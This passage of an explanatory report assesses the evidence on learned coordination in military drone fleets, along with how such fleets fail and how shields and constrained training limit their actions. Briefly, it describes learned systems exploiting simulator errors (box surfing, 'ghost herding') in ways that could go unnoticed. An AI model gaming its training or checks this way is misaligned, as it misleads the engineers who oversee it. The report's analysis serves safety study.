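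The US Army's demonstration at Grafenwöhr in Germany on 12 November 2026 involved more aircraft but is even less well documented. An uncrewed ground vehicle launched 18 drones, which carried out what the Army called a coordinated autonomous attack on a practice target. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) uses the word "swarms". *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера й запускає рій* (GSMinfo, 2026) is more careful, noting that the Army has not explained how the system worked, so the drones may have exchanged information or may each have followed a prepared task. *Американський наземний робот запустив рій із 18 дронів-камікадзе* (24 Канал) adds that the Army has not disclosed how the operator and the software divided the work. To a spectator, drones that negotiated their roles would look much the same as drones following prepared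 flight paths with staggered timings.

The public description of one defensive system also leaves unclear whether its coordination was learned. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that a group of its drones formed a three-dimensional "wall" in front of an opposing swarm at a US Army event. Forming a wall is a group behaviour, but engineers can specify it without learning by defining a set of positions and assigning drones to them.

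### DARPA's programmes and the Gripen flights

The best-known defence flights with learned behaviour involve only one aircraft controlled by a learned agent at a time. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran simulated dogfights as a prelude to its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. An agent that Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. ACE then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In April 2024, DARPA announced that machine-learning agents had flown the X-62A in close-range engagements against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, and that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during them.

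Shield AI, which makes Hivemind, bought Heron Systems in 2021 and so has experience with pilots trained by machine learning. That experience makes it more plausible that some of Hivemind's behaviour in the CCA flights was learned. It is much weaker evidence that the aircraft learned to coordinate, because engineers could combine a learned controller for each jet with a programmed layer that assigns roles.

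Saab and the German company Helsing reported a similar result in June 2025. Helsing's agent, Centaur, controlled a Gripen E fighter in longer-range combat tests on three flights, with a pilot aboard. On the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D. The agent had no learning partner to share a task with.

An aircraft that learns to fly alone against an opponent does not have to assign credit among teammates or agree with a partner. Two copies of an excellent solo pilot could still choose the same airspace or the same task. Success with one learned aircraft is therefore evidence about how flight skills transfer from simulator to jet, but not about teamwork.

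DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme is closer to that problem. Its stated goal is autonomy for several aircraft operating beyond visual range, where each must act on uncertain sensor information. This goal matches the decentralised model of a team quite well, but it isn't evidence that a jointly trained group has flown.

DARPA's earlier programme OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) used large numbers of vehicles but relied mainly on programmed behaviour. It aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. After the last field experiment, in late 2021, the contractor Raytheon BBN reported that one operator had controlled 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles. Operators chose from a library of group behaviours that engineers had prepared, and the software allocated vehicles to them. OFFSET is good evidence that one person can direct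 a large group in a trial, which is part of what armed forces want from MARL but may be able to get without it.

### Simulated fleets

Researchers usually publish the learning method in simulation studies, so the main doubt is instead whether the results would hold elsewhere. The US Army Research Laboratory's simulated predators from 2018, described earlier, are an early example. Researchers at the laboratory later studied combining military doctrine, written as rules, with learned policies in simulated engagements. People can inspect the rules, which makes the approach attractive for assurance, but the combined behaviour still needs testing because a learned part can change the situations in which a rule applies.

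In a 2023 air-combat study by Selmonaj and colleagues in Switzerland, low-level policies controlled individual aircraft and a commander policy gave them broad orders. The low-level policies were trained first, partly by self-play, and the commander then learned to use them. This arrangement leaves the commander with fewer choices and lets an inspector read its orders as well as the steering commands. However, the commander learns with particular low-level policies, so replacing one could invalidate what it has learned. The study was done in simulation, as were the group's later studies with more realistic flight.

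A Finnish master's thesis gives unusually full figures for a larger group. Leskinen (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vehicle Hunting Missions*, used MAPPO to train 24 simulated naval drone boats that had to find and destroy a ship at an unknown position. His reference controller followed hand-written rules and always knew where the ship was. With 40 runs in each scenario, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

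| Scenario | Learned controller succeeded | Learned controller ran out of time | Reference controller succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary target | 35 (88%) | 4 | 40 (100%) |
| Stationary target, with jamming | 31 (78%) | 7 | Not tested |
| Moving target | 2 (5%) | 3 | 8 (20%) |

The first row understates how well the learned controller performed once its boats had found the ship. Leskinen attributes the timeouts to boats that never found it, a failure that was impossible for the reference controller. In the other 36 runs, the learned fleet succeeded 35 times. But searching was half the task, and the boats had not learned to do it. They travelled in a straight line until the ship came into view, even though the reward included a term meant to encourage exploration. A fair test of learning against hand-written rules would give both controllers the same information.

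Leskinen treats the result under jamming as a sign of robustness, since the boats had not encountered jamming in training. The sample is too small to show much more than that the controller did not fail completely. The 95% confidence intervals are about 74 to 95% without jamming and about 62 to 88% with it, so the true loss could be negligible or quite large. The simulated jamming was also limited to the area near the ship, where it removed half the radio messages and all satellite positions.

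The learned fleet's success rate fell to 5% against a moving ship. The fleet had trained only against stationary ships, because the reward did not work properly when the target moved. The reference controller, which was not trained, also fell, from 100% to 20%, so much of the learned fleet's drop came from the task being harder. There were too few successes to tell whether the rest of the drop was more than chance.

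Training was also unstable, with average success swinging between about 40% and 100% in the later part of the run. Leskinen saved the network whenever its recent average reached a new high and evaluated the best one. That is a normal way to pick a policy, but the 88% therefore comes from the best network in a single training run. Another run with different random numbers might have produced a different result.

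The boats learned to move evasively after sighting the ship, in a way broadly similar to the reference controller, but they developed no new tactics. Leskinen isn't sure why the evasive movement emerged. It may have reduced losses and so earned more reward, or it may be a by-product of many small steering corrections. In either case, an observer who saw only the tracks would probably call it a tactic. His measures (success, time, losses and hits) also don't show whether the boats depended on one another. The partner swaps or pair comparisons described earlier could have tested this.

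The simulator omitted collisions between boats, a basic hazard for a real fleet, so training gave the boats no reason to keep apart. Even so, Leskinen considers the setting more demanding than most earlier work, which typically used fewer agents, shorter tasks and undefended targets.

### Learned group flight with real quadrotors

The best-documented transfer of a learned group policy from simulation to real aircraft comes from civilian research with quadrotors (drones with four rotors). In 2021, Batra and colleagues at the University of Southern California trained a policy in simulation, then ran it on palm-sized drones without further training. Each drone had its own copy of the network, which received the relative positions and velocities of neighbouring drones and controlled that drone's motors. No central controller directed the drones' movements.

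In simulation, the drones flew in tight formations, split up to avoid moving obstacles and chased a target together. The real drones had simpler tasks, holding their positions as a group and swapping places without colliding. Swapping places is still a coordination problem, much like meeting in a narrow gap.

Huang and several of the same researchers added fixed obstacles in 2023. The method worked in simulation with up to 32 drones at an obstacle density of 80%, and on real hardware with eight drones at a density of 20%. The hardware tests therefore involved far fewer drones and less clutter, although eight drones still form 28 pairs that can collide.

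The researchers published how the drones in these experiments learned and what they did afterwards, which the defence flights leave open. The experiments show that several drones can share a room under a decentralised policy, despite imperfect simulation and the effects of real motors and air. In the hardware tests, the researchers gave each drone a destination, so the drones learned to share space but did not have to divide a task. The drones also received their neighbours' positions as numbers, whereas a military aircraft might have to find its neighbours with a camera in rain or rely on a radio link that an opponent is jamming.

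### The evidence on military service

Sorted by how the behaviour came about, the public record looks like this:

| Behaviour | Simulation | Trials with real vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by a group | Army laboratory's predators; hierarchical air combat; 24 naval drone boats | Small quadrotors in civilian research |
| Learned by one aircraft | DARPA's 2020 dogfights | X-62A; Gripen E |
| Group, mainly programmed | Some of OFFSET's vehicles | OFFSET |
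| Group, method undisclosed | Opponents and leader in the Navy test | CCA formation; Navy jets; British trial; Grafenwöhr; Lockheed Martin's "wall" |

None of these cases is a jointly trained fleet in military service. Drone groups coordinated by other methods have probably been used in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones in attacks. This is evidence of coordination in service, but it doesn't establish that the drones were trained together.

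An armed force may have a fleet that has learned to coordinate without this being public, since companies keep their methods from competitors and armed forces keep theirs from opponents. But defence companies are usually keen to advertise their use of AI, and they would have good reason to publicise a group of jets that had learned to work together. Their silence is weak evidence that most of the coordination in these trials is programmed, or at least that learning plays a smaller part than the announcements suggest.

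Even less has been published about reliability. Dstl does not report how many flights failed or how often an operator stepped in during the eight weeks of British experiments, though both must have happened. Published descriptions of the Navy test do not give these counts either. Outsiders can estimate a rough error range for Leskinen's simulated boats from his 40 runs, but they have no comparable numbers for any of the real military groups.

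## How a trained fleet fails outside its training conditions

A policy's test score is an average over the conditions in which engineers tested it. Suppose the search team finds the boat in 95% of calm searches and 20% of gusty ones. If 2% of the simulated searches are gusty, the team succeeds in 93.5% of them. If the team then works over a stretch of sea where 40% of searches are gusty, the same policy succeeds in only 65%:

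$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 20\% = 93.5\%, \qquad 0.60 \times 95\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 65\%.$$

*Distribution shift* is this kind of difference between training conditions and conditions of use. In this example, the shift only makes a known weakness appear more often. Conditions that never came up in training are worse, because the score gives no information about them.

In a fleet, each vehicle's conditions also include the behaviour of the others. If a gust makes aircraft 1 react in a way that never occurred in training, aircraft 2 flying beside it is also outside its training conditions, even if the gust missed aircraft 2.

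### New surroundings and simulator errors

In *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how much a change of layout can affect performance. Three simulated drones had to catch two targets that moved twice as fast as the drones, in an arena with five obstacles. A drone trained by the researchers' own method, HOLA, succeeded in 82% of runs with teammates it had not trained alongside, and about 14% of runs involved a collision. When the researchers changed the layout to three or four randomly placed obstacles, still with unfamiliar teammates, the success rate fell to 44% and the share of runs with a collision rose to 55%.

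None of the six other training methods did better in the new layouts, where their success rates ranged from 25% to 43%. More than half of the runs ended in collisions under every method. Li and colleagues conclude that HOLA copes effectively with both kinds of novelty, but this is hard to accept given that collision rate and HOLA's lead of about two runs in 150 over the next best method.

In a further test where teammates also joined and left during a run, however, HOLA's capture rate was higher in unfamiliar layouts (about 85%) than in the familiar one (about 73%). The unfamiliar layouts had three obstacles instead of one, which the researchers think gave the drones more places to corner a target. New conditions can be easier than the training conditions, so a good result in one new setting is weak evidence that a policy is robust in general.

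Training can also produce strategies that exploit errors in the simulator, as it did with box surfing in the hide-and-seek game. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious error. The study used an optimiser to plan how a group of vehicles could protect an asset from an approaching swarm whose members steer away from the protectors. The simplest model tracked each protector's falling probability of survival but left its influence on the swarm unchanged, so a vehicle that had almost certainly been destroyed still repelled swarm members at full strength. The optimiser exploited this error, producing plans that looked much more effective than they were. Walton and colleagues call the effect "ghost herding".

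They tried two repairs. One weights each vehicle's influence by its probability of survival, and the other removes the vehicle from the model once that probability falls below 50%. With either repair, the model agreed much better with random simulations in which destroyed vehicles disappeared. The plans came from optimisation, not learning, but a fleet could learn to exploit the same error in training. This would be harder to spot than box surfing because the vehicles' movements broke no visible law of physics.

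Tests on real vehicles remove only some of these errors. Li and colleagues ran their policies on small quadrotors and four-legged robots without retraining. Twelve cameras tracked the quadrotors 120 times a second in a 3.6 by 5 metre arena. A computer on the ground ran the policy and radioed commands to each drone about ten times a second. As in the civilian quadrotor tests described earlier, the drones did not have to find their neighbours with their own sensors.

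### Lost and faulty vehicles

Losing a vehicle reduces a fleet's capacity and may also leave the remaining vehicles in a team unlike any they trained in. Simulations with scripted vehicles isolate the loss of capacity. In one scenario in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026), vehicles divide an area into sectors, search them and return to base, while random failures remove vehicles at a constant rate $\lambda$. An area counts as searched only if the data reach the base.

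A vehicle with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ that needs time $T$ to cover its sector survives with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. For a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and a five-hour sector, this probability is 61%. Doubling the fleet halves each sector and, ignoring travel time, raises it to 78%. If a second vehicle carries a full copy of the data and the two fail independently, the data from a five-hour sector are recovered 85% of the time.

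Clark and colleagues found that letting nearby vehicles exchange data changed the form of the relationship between fleet size and performance, as well as the amount searched. Across their scenarios, they also found sharp break points between success and failure, which they say are often impossible to predict by intuition or simple calculation. They describe these results as properties of the models, which hardware tests have yet to confirm.

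A faulty vehicle that stays in the team can do more harm than a missing one. In *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2024) used QMIX to train six agents to cut down trees, some of which needed several agents at once. In 100 test episodes, one agent acted at random from the 51st onwards, and the team's reward fell substantially. An agent earns nothing while it waits at a tree for a partner that has wandered off, and it never needed to learn during training when to stop waiting.

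Pina and colleagues trained another team in which one agent acted at random for 200,000 of the 2 million training steps. This team did as well as the original under normal conditions and better when one agent failed. But when two agents failed in testing, a team trained with two failures seemed to do worse than one trained with none. The researchers suggest that two failures made the training confusing. The failures also lasted longer, for 700,000 steps, more than a third of the training, so it isn't clear whether their number or their duration caused the worse result.

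### Late and missing messages

Old information can turn a stable group into an unstable one. Suppose an aircraft corrects its distance from a neighbour by half of the measured error in each round. If the measurement is up to date, an error of 1 metre shrinks to 50 centimetres, then 25, then 12.5. If the measurement is three rounds old, the rule becomes

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.5\,e_{t-3}.$$

The aircraft now keeps correcting an error it has already removed. It overshoots by 1.25 metres, swings back to 1.5 metres on the original side, and swings further each time after that. If the measurements were two rounds old, the same aircraft following the same rule would still swing, but the swings would die out.

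An engineer who wrote this rule could calculate the longest safe delay. In a trained policy, the strength of the correction is hard to read from the network and probably varies with the situation, so engineers have to find the limit by testing. Delay also affects what happens when swarms meet. Walton and colleagues cite simulations by Kolon and Schwartz in which the delay, the strength of the members' influence on each other and the angle of approach determined whether colliding swarms merged into a flock, circled together or scattered.

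When a message is lost, the policy still needs some input in its place. If the software fills the gap with zeros, a policy trained without gaps may treat them as a real message, such as a neighbour at zero distance. Engineers can drop and delay messages at random during training, but the policy then trains only on the kinds of loss they thought to simulate. Leskinen's simulated boats had no such training but still succeeded in most runs with jamming and a stationary target.

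### Private conventions and unfamiliar partners

Giving an agent new partners can expose habits that its team developed in training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains how such habits arise, using a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever from the first nine, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. A pair that trains together learns to pull one particular 1-point lever every time, but a pair from another training run probably learns a different one. Two strangers who each pick at random from the nine match only once in nine attempts and score 0.11 on average, so they should both choose the 0.9 lever. Ordinary training for the highest team score would never teach this choice, because partners who train together can score more with a 1-point lever.

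A *convention* is a set of strategies that work well together, like driving on the right. Conventions are hard to avoid in the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and try together to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number, and a hint can carry extra meaning if both players have learned the same code. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which established the game as a test for AI, noted that training runs with similar scores can learn very different conventions.

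Hu and colleagues measured what these codes cost when partners change. For each of four training methods they trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three random seeds, and then paired the agents with each other:

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
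| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

With standard self-play, one agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". The extra task, predicting whether a card is safe to play or discard, encourages agents to act on facts about the cards. *Other-play* works on the conventions directly. It relabels interchangeable parts of the game, here the colours, separately for each agent in each training game, and looks for the policy with the best average result:

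$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^{1}, \phi(\pi^{2}))\right],$$

where $J$ is the team's expected score and $\phi$ is a random relabelling. A code based on one particular colour fails under this training, because the partner sees that colour under another name.

The drop to 2.52 partly reflects the differences in network design. A published self-play agent, which the researchers picked because it did well with others, scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. The same agent averaged 9.15 with 20 human players, while the best other-play agent averaged 15.75 with the same players. Testing an agent with near-copies of itself can therefore greatly overstate how well it will work with other partners.

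Training agents to work with unfamiliar partners can also lower their performance. In the penalty game, left and right are interchangeable, so other-play would teach both aircraft to turn back for 2 points instead of passing each other for 10. Ships avoid this problem with a published rule that two power-driven vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard. Outsiders can learn a written convention like this without joining the training run.

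Later work on Hanabi has narrowed the gap but not closed it everywhere. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reported that other-play agents lost even more points with unfamiliar partners in three-player games than in two-player games, and introduced a method with a much smaller drop. The agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) learned through self-play but scored about as well with separately trained copies as with itself, so training together does not always produce private codes. Working with people remains difficult. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests agents with stand-ins trained on records of human games, and calls for new techniques that make better use of limited human data.

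The pursuit experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same weakness in simulated drones. They gave each trained drone two teammates from a pool of hand-written and partly learned controllers. Drones trained with MAPPO, or with another method that assumes a fixed team, succeeded in at most 40% of runs. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with partners saved at various stages of their own learning, reached 72%. HOLA, which gives more training time to partners that cooperate badly, reached 82%. HOLA's lead over MAPPO shrank in the new layouts, where it succeeded in 44% of runs and MAPPO in 35%, so training with varied partners did not make up for training in too few environments.

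Training partners also have to vary in the right way. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) repeats the criticism that agents trained with a population of partners adapt little beyond what they saw in that population. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that if every training partner sticks to one convention, the agent learns always to give way, even to a partner that could have switched to a better one.

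Sriraman and colleagues' remedy starts with a table of scores for every pairing of agents. Agents with similar rows work well with the same partners, so an algorithm groups them into one convention. The researchers then train intermediate partners that can each follow only some of the conventions, and train the final agent with those partners. The final agent has to test which conventions a new partner can follow and steer the pair towards the best one they share. They report better results than existing methods, but only in two-player tasks. In a fleet of 20, several vehicles might try to steer the group towards different conventions at once.

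### Common-mode failure

A *common-mode failure* is a failure of many units at once from one shared cause. If every vehicle in a fleet runs the same network, that network is an obvious shared cause. The usual argument for a fleet is that it can lose a few vehicles and carry on. The search simulations by Clark and colleagues support this, as does the team that Pina and colleagues trained with one failure, but both examples involve vehicles that fail separately.

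Take 20 vehicles, each of which has a 5% chance of failing in a certain condition, such as low sun on the water. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than half the fleet fails is

$$\sum_{k=11}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{20-k} \approx 5 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about 5 in 10 billion. Now suppose all 20 share one policy and one trigger, so that either all of them fail or none does. The chance of losing more than half the fleet is then 5%, about 100 million times higher. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, since $20 \times 0.05 = 1$.

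An engineer who records only average losses would see no difference between these fleets. Over 100 missions, the independent fleet typically loses vehicles one or two at a time, while the other fleet completes about 95 missions without a fault and loses every vehicle in the rest. A short series of trials could easily miss this problem, because a fleet with a 5% chance of failure per mission has a 36% chance of completing 20 missions without one.

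Real fleets fall between the two extremes, but even a small shared risk is enough to account for most of the chance of a large loss. If the shared trigger contributes only one percentage point of each vehicle's 5% chance of failure, the chance of losing more than half the fleet is still about 1%. Manufacturers' figures for single-vehicle reliability are of little help in estimating this chance, because they do not separate shared causes of failure from individual ones.

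Using different policies would reduce the risk. If ten vehicles ran one policy and ten ran another, and the two failed independently, both halves would fail together in 0.25% of cases. However, engineers who train both policies in the same simulator may give them the same blind spot. The two policies would also have to cooperate, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar partners. Training them together would help, but would also make them more likely to share habits and weaknesses. Whether shared weaknesses or poor cooperation is the greater risk depends on how closely the vehicles have to work together.

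### The US Navy's drone-boat tests

Press accounts from 2025 describe several failures in US Navy tests of uncrewed boats. Reuters reported in August that one boat stalled during a July test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

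An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Two other sources said that after the accidents the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Reuters report does not establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

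In an earlier failure, in May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed them to shore until nine the next morning, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

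Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril replied that a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats ashore, and that engineers fixed it before testing resumed. The company accused the press of picking isolated incidents out of thousands of tests a year. It acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot", but argued that large integration exercises are the right place to discover such faults. Its point about testing is fair, but it doesn't answer the sailors' complaint that company representatives had misguided the military.

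None of these accounts reports that the boats had learned to coordinate, or that a trained policy caused any of the failures. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the failures as AI malfunctions because the boats navigate and make decisions autonomously, but hand-written software can do both. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it adds no independent evidence about the cause.

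These failures are still relevant to trained fleets because the underlying problems don't depend on learning. In May, a fault in common software apparently caused a common-mode failure that stopped many boats at once. In July, one company's boat failed to avoid another company's boat that behaved unexpectedly. A trained fleet would run on similar radios and interfaces, so it could fail in these ways as well as through faults in its policy.

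### When two fleets meet

An opponent's fleet is an especially severe unfamiliar condition. Self-play prepares a team for opponents trained in the same simulator, whereas a real opponent has its own vehicles, software and tactics. Researchers have also trained opponents to exploit strong learned policies, and these can win with behaviour that would fail against other opponents. Once two fleets react to each other, they form a larger system that neither owner could test beforehand, because neither has the other's policy.

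Some analysts fear that a trained fleet could escalate a confrontation before people could intervene. Suppose fleet A answers each move by fleet B with one that is $a$ times as strong, and B answers with one that is $b$ times as strong. After $n$ full exchanges, the moves are $(ab)^n$ times as strong as the original. If both owners set their fleets to respond 1.2 times as strongly, which might look only slightly firm, and each exchange takes one second, the intensity grows 38-fold in ten seconds. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, it would die away. Neither owner can tell which will happen from its own fleet alone, because the outcome depends on the product $ab$.

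The standard analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the US market regulators' report, a firm used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to recent trading volume and without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Share indices that were already down fell another 5 to 6% in minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. A later study by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-speed traders made the crash worse but did not start it.

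Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, argues in his 2018 book *Army of None* that such events would be harder to stop in war, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone but no outside authority can pause a war. Each side could pause its own fleet, but it would risk the other side not doing the same.

There is little direct evidence about escalation. In a wargame published in 2020 by RAND, an American policy institute, people played governments in a future crisis in East Asia and could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also argued that machines are worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. But this was a single game, and its machines were represented by rules and descriptions rather than trained policies. It shows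 that informed people found this kind of escalation plausible, but it can't show how often it would occur.

Sceptics of the analogy point out that a trade takes a fraction of a second and can be repeated almost without limit, while vehicles take time to travel and run out of fuel. The 38-fold growth in the example would stop once a fleet had nothing more to send. Fleets also normally need permission to use force. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that armed forces have strong reasons of their own to avoid weapons they cannot control. How far an operator could intervene in practice depends on the time and information available.

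Another objection is that losing a machine may provoke less anger than losing a crew. When Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's experimental wargames, players also responded less aggressively to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In both cases, though, people had time to decide how to respond. These examples are good evidence that leaders can contain a crisis over lost machines, but they do not cover an exchange between fleets that ends before any leader hears of it.

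## Limits enforced on the fleet's actions

Nobody can test a fleet in every condition it will meet, so engineers also look for ways to rule out certain actions regardless of what the policy outputs. They can build a limit into training, or add a separate component that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out.

### Constrained training

In constrained training, each violation of a rule, such as a collision, adds to a *cost* that the algorithm tracks separately from the reward. The problem becomes

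$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le c,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the team's expected reward, $C(\pi)$ its expected cost per mission and $c$ the limit. A common method subtracts $\mu\,C(\pi)$ from the reward and adjusts the multiplier $\mu$ as training goes on:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,[C(\pi) - c]\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the team exceeds the limit and falls once the team is back within it. Engineers can therefore state an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing a penalty. But a rising multiplier acts like a growing penalty, so it could discourage a useful manoeuvre, as penalties do in the penalty game.

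Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) point out in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that constrained learning bounds the expected total cost but not what happens in each state. If the limit is an average of one collision per 100 missions, a team that has five collisions in one mission out of 500 and none in the others still meets it.

In theory, a limit of zero would close this gap, because costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means no violations. In practice, the algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of simulated missions, which may not include the rare ones that end in a collision.

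### How a shield works

A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated rule. Engineers need a model of the environment to build a shield, but they don't need to understand the policy.

A shield can stop the search aircraft from flying too far to get home, even though their reward has no term for fuel. In a simple example, one aircraft moves along a line of squares with its base at square 0, and every step in the air burns one unit of fuel, including hovering.

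1. Engineers write the rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about time. G means "always", X means "at the next step", and "p W q" means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never happens. The fuel rule is G ¬(no fuel and away from base), where ¬ means "not".
2. Software turns the rule into a monitor that enters a "bad" state as soon as nothing can repair a violation. It combines the monitor with the model of the environment. The result is a *safety game*, in which the aircraft chooses an action and then has to cope with any outcome the model allows.
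3. The software computes the states from which the aircraft can always keep the rule. It starts with every state that is not bad and removes those where every action might lead outside the remaining set. With 1 unit of fuel, this removes distances of 2 or more. The next round removes distances of 3 or more with 2 units, and so on until nothing changes. The surviving states are those where the distance home is no greater than the fuel.
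4. In flight, the shield permits only actions that stay within this set. At distance 3 with 4 units left, the aircraft may hover or turn back. Flying outwards would leave it at distance 4 with 3 units, so the shield blocks that move and substitutes a permitted one.

A shield like this never interferes with a policy that already keeps the rule, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. But it blocks any action that could lead to a violation, even if the chance is one in a million. In a windy environment, where a rare gust could cause a violation, this may rule out most actions.

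Allowing a small risk would be more practical, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of failure and leave every acceptable policy alone. To illustrate their argument, suppose a coin toss sends an aircraft into one of two valleys. Each valley has a safe detour and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the rule allows a crash probability of up to 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the first valley meets the rule, while one that takes it in both valleys always crashes. The two policies act identically in the first valley, so a shield that observes only what happens there must either block the acceptable policy or let the unacceptable one through. The proof concerns a single agent, but the problem also applies to fleets because it arises even with one vehicle.

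### Shields for several vehicles

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields to groups of learning agents in 2021. They proposed a central shield for the whole group and a factored version that divides the state space among several shields, each responsible for the agents in its part. A central shield can permit every safe combination of actions, but it needs every agent's state and proposed action. It also has to cover every arrangement of the agents, and five search aircraft on 100 squares can be arranged in 10 billion ways.

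Later researchers split the shield further, into a list of permitted actions for each agent. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use a two-agent example in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to show what this can lose. In terms of the narrow gap, aircraft A and B can each enter or wait, and they collide only if both enter:

| Type of shield | Combinations it permits | What it needs in operation |
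|---|---|---|
| Central | A enters, B waits; A waits, B enters; both wait | Both aircraft's states and proposed actions |
| Separate lists, with no promises | Both wait | Each aircraft's own observations |
| Contract: "B always waits" | A enters, B waits; both wait | Each aircraft's own observations, and agreement on the contract |

When each aircraft has a separate list of allowed actions, every action on the list must be safe whatever the other aircraft does. Entering is safe for A only if B waits, and nothing guarantees that B will. The same is true for B, so the shield forbids both from entering.

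In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) add memory to local shields. A designer describes safe sequences of situations for the whole group. Software then gives each agent a shield that tracks which of those situations fit what the agent has observed so far. Even two agents that can see nothing can reach their targets, because the shields work like a timetable that tells each one when to move. This works only if the starting position is known exactly.

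Adalat and colleagues use *contracts*. Each agent must meet a guarantee written in temporal logic, and the guarantees together must imply the rule for the whole group. In one of their test tasks, two agents have to stand on pressure plates to hold doors open for a third, the runner. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without guarantees, a door might close at any time, so the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, and it never reaches the goal. If the other two agents are guaranteed to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, it can go through.

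The software checks all the promises together, which resolves their apparent circular dependence. For every state that the group can reach, it looks for a list of actions for each agent. Any combination of actions from these lists must keep all the promises for another step and lead to a state where such lists exist again. If the group starts in a state that has such lists, no promise can be the first to fail. The learning algorithm then tries different certified contracts for a few missions at a time, changing them only between missions, and favours those with a higher team reward.

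For three of the six test tasks, including the one with the doors, a contract could enforce the chosen rule, but no set of separate lists could do so directly. With contracts, rewards were nearly as high as those of a learner with central control. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time to build the library of contracts, which can require a large search. For a line of cars with only two learning drivers, the search covered 12,001 candidates and certified 22.

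All the default tests had two or three learning agents. The guarantee requires a finite model that includes every outcome that can really happen, and each agent must be able to work out its permitted actions from its own observations. The researchers supplied the vocabulary for the promises, such as "has not abandoned the plate", so the search chose among forms of cooperation that people had already thought of.

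### Control barrier functions

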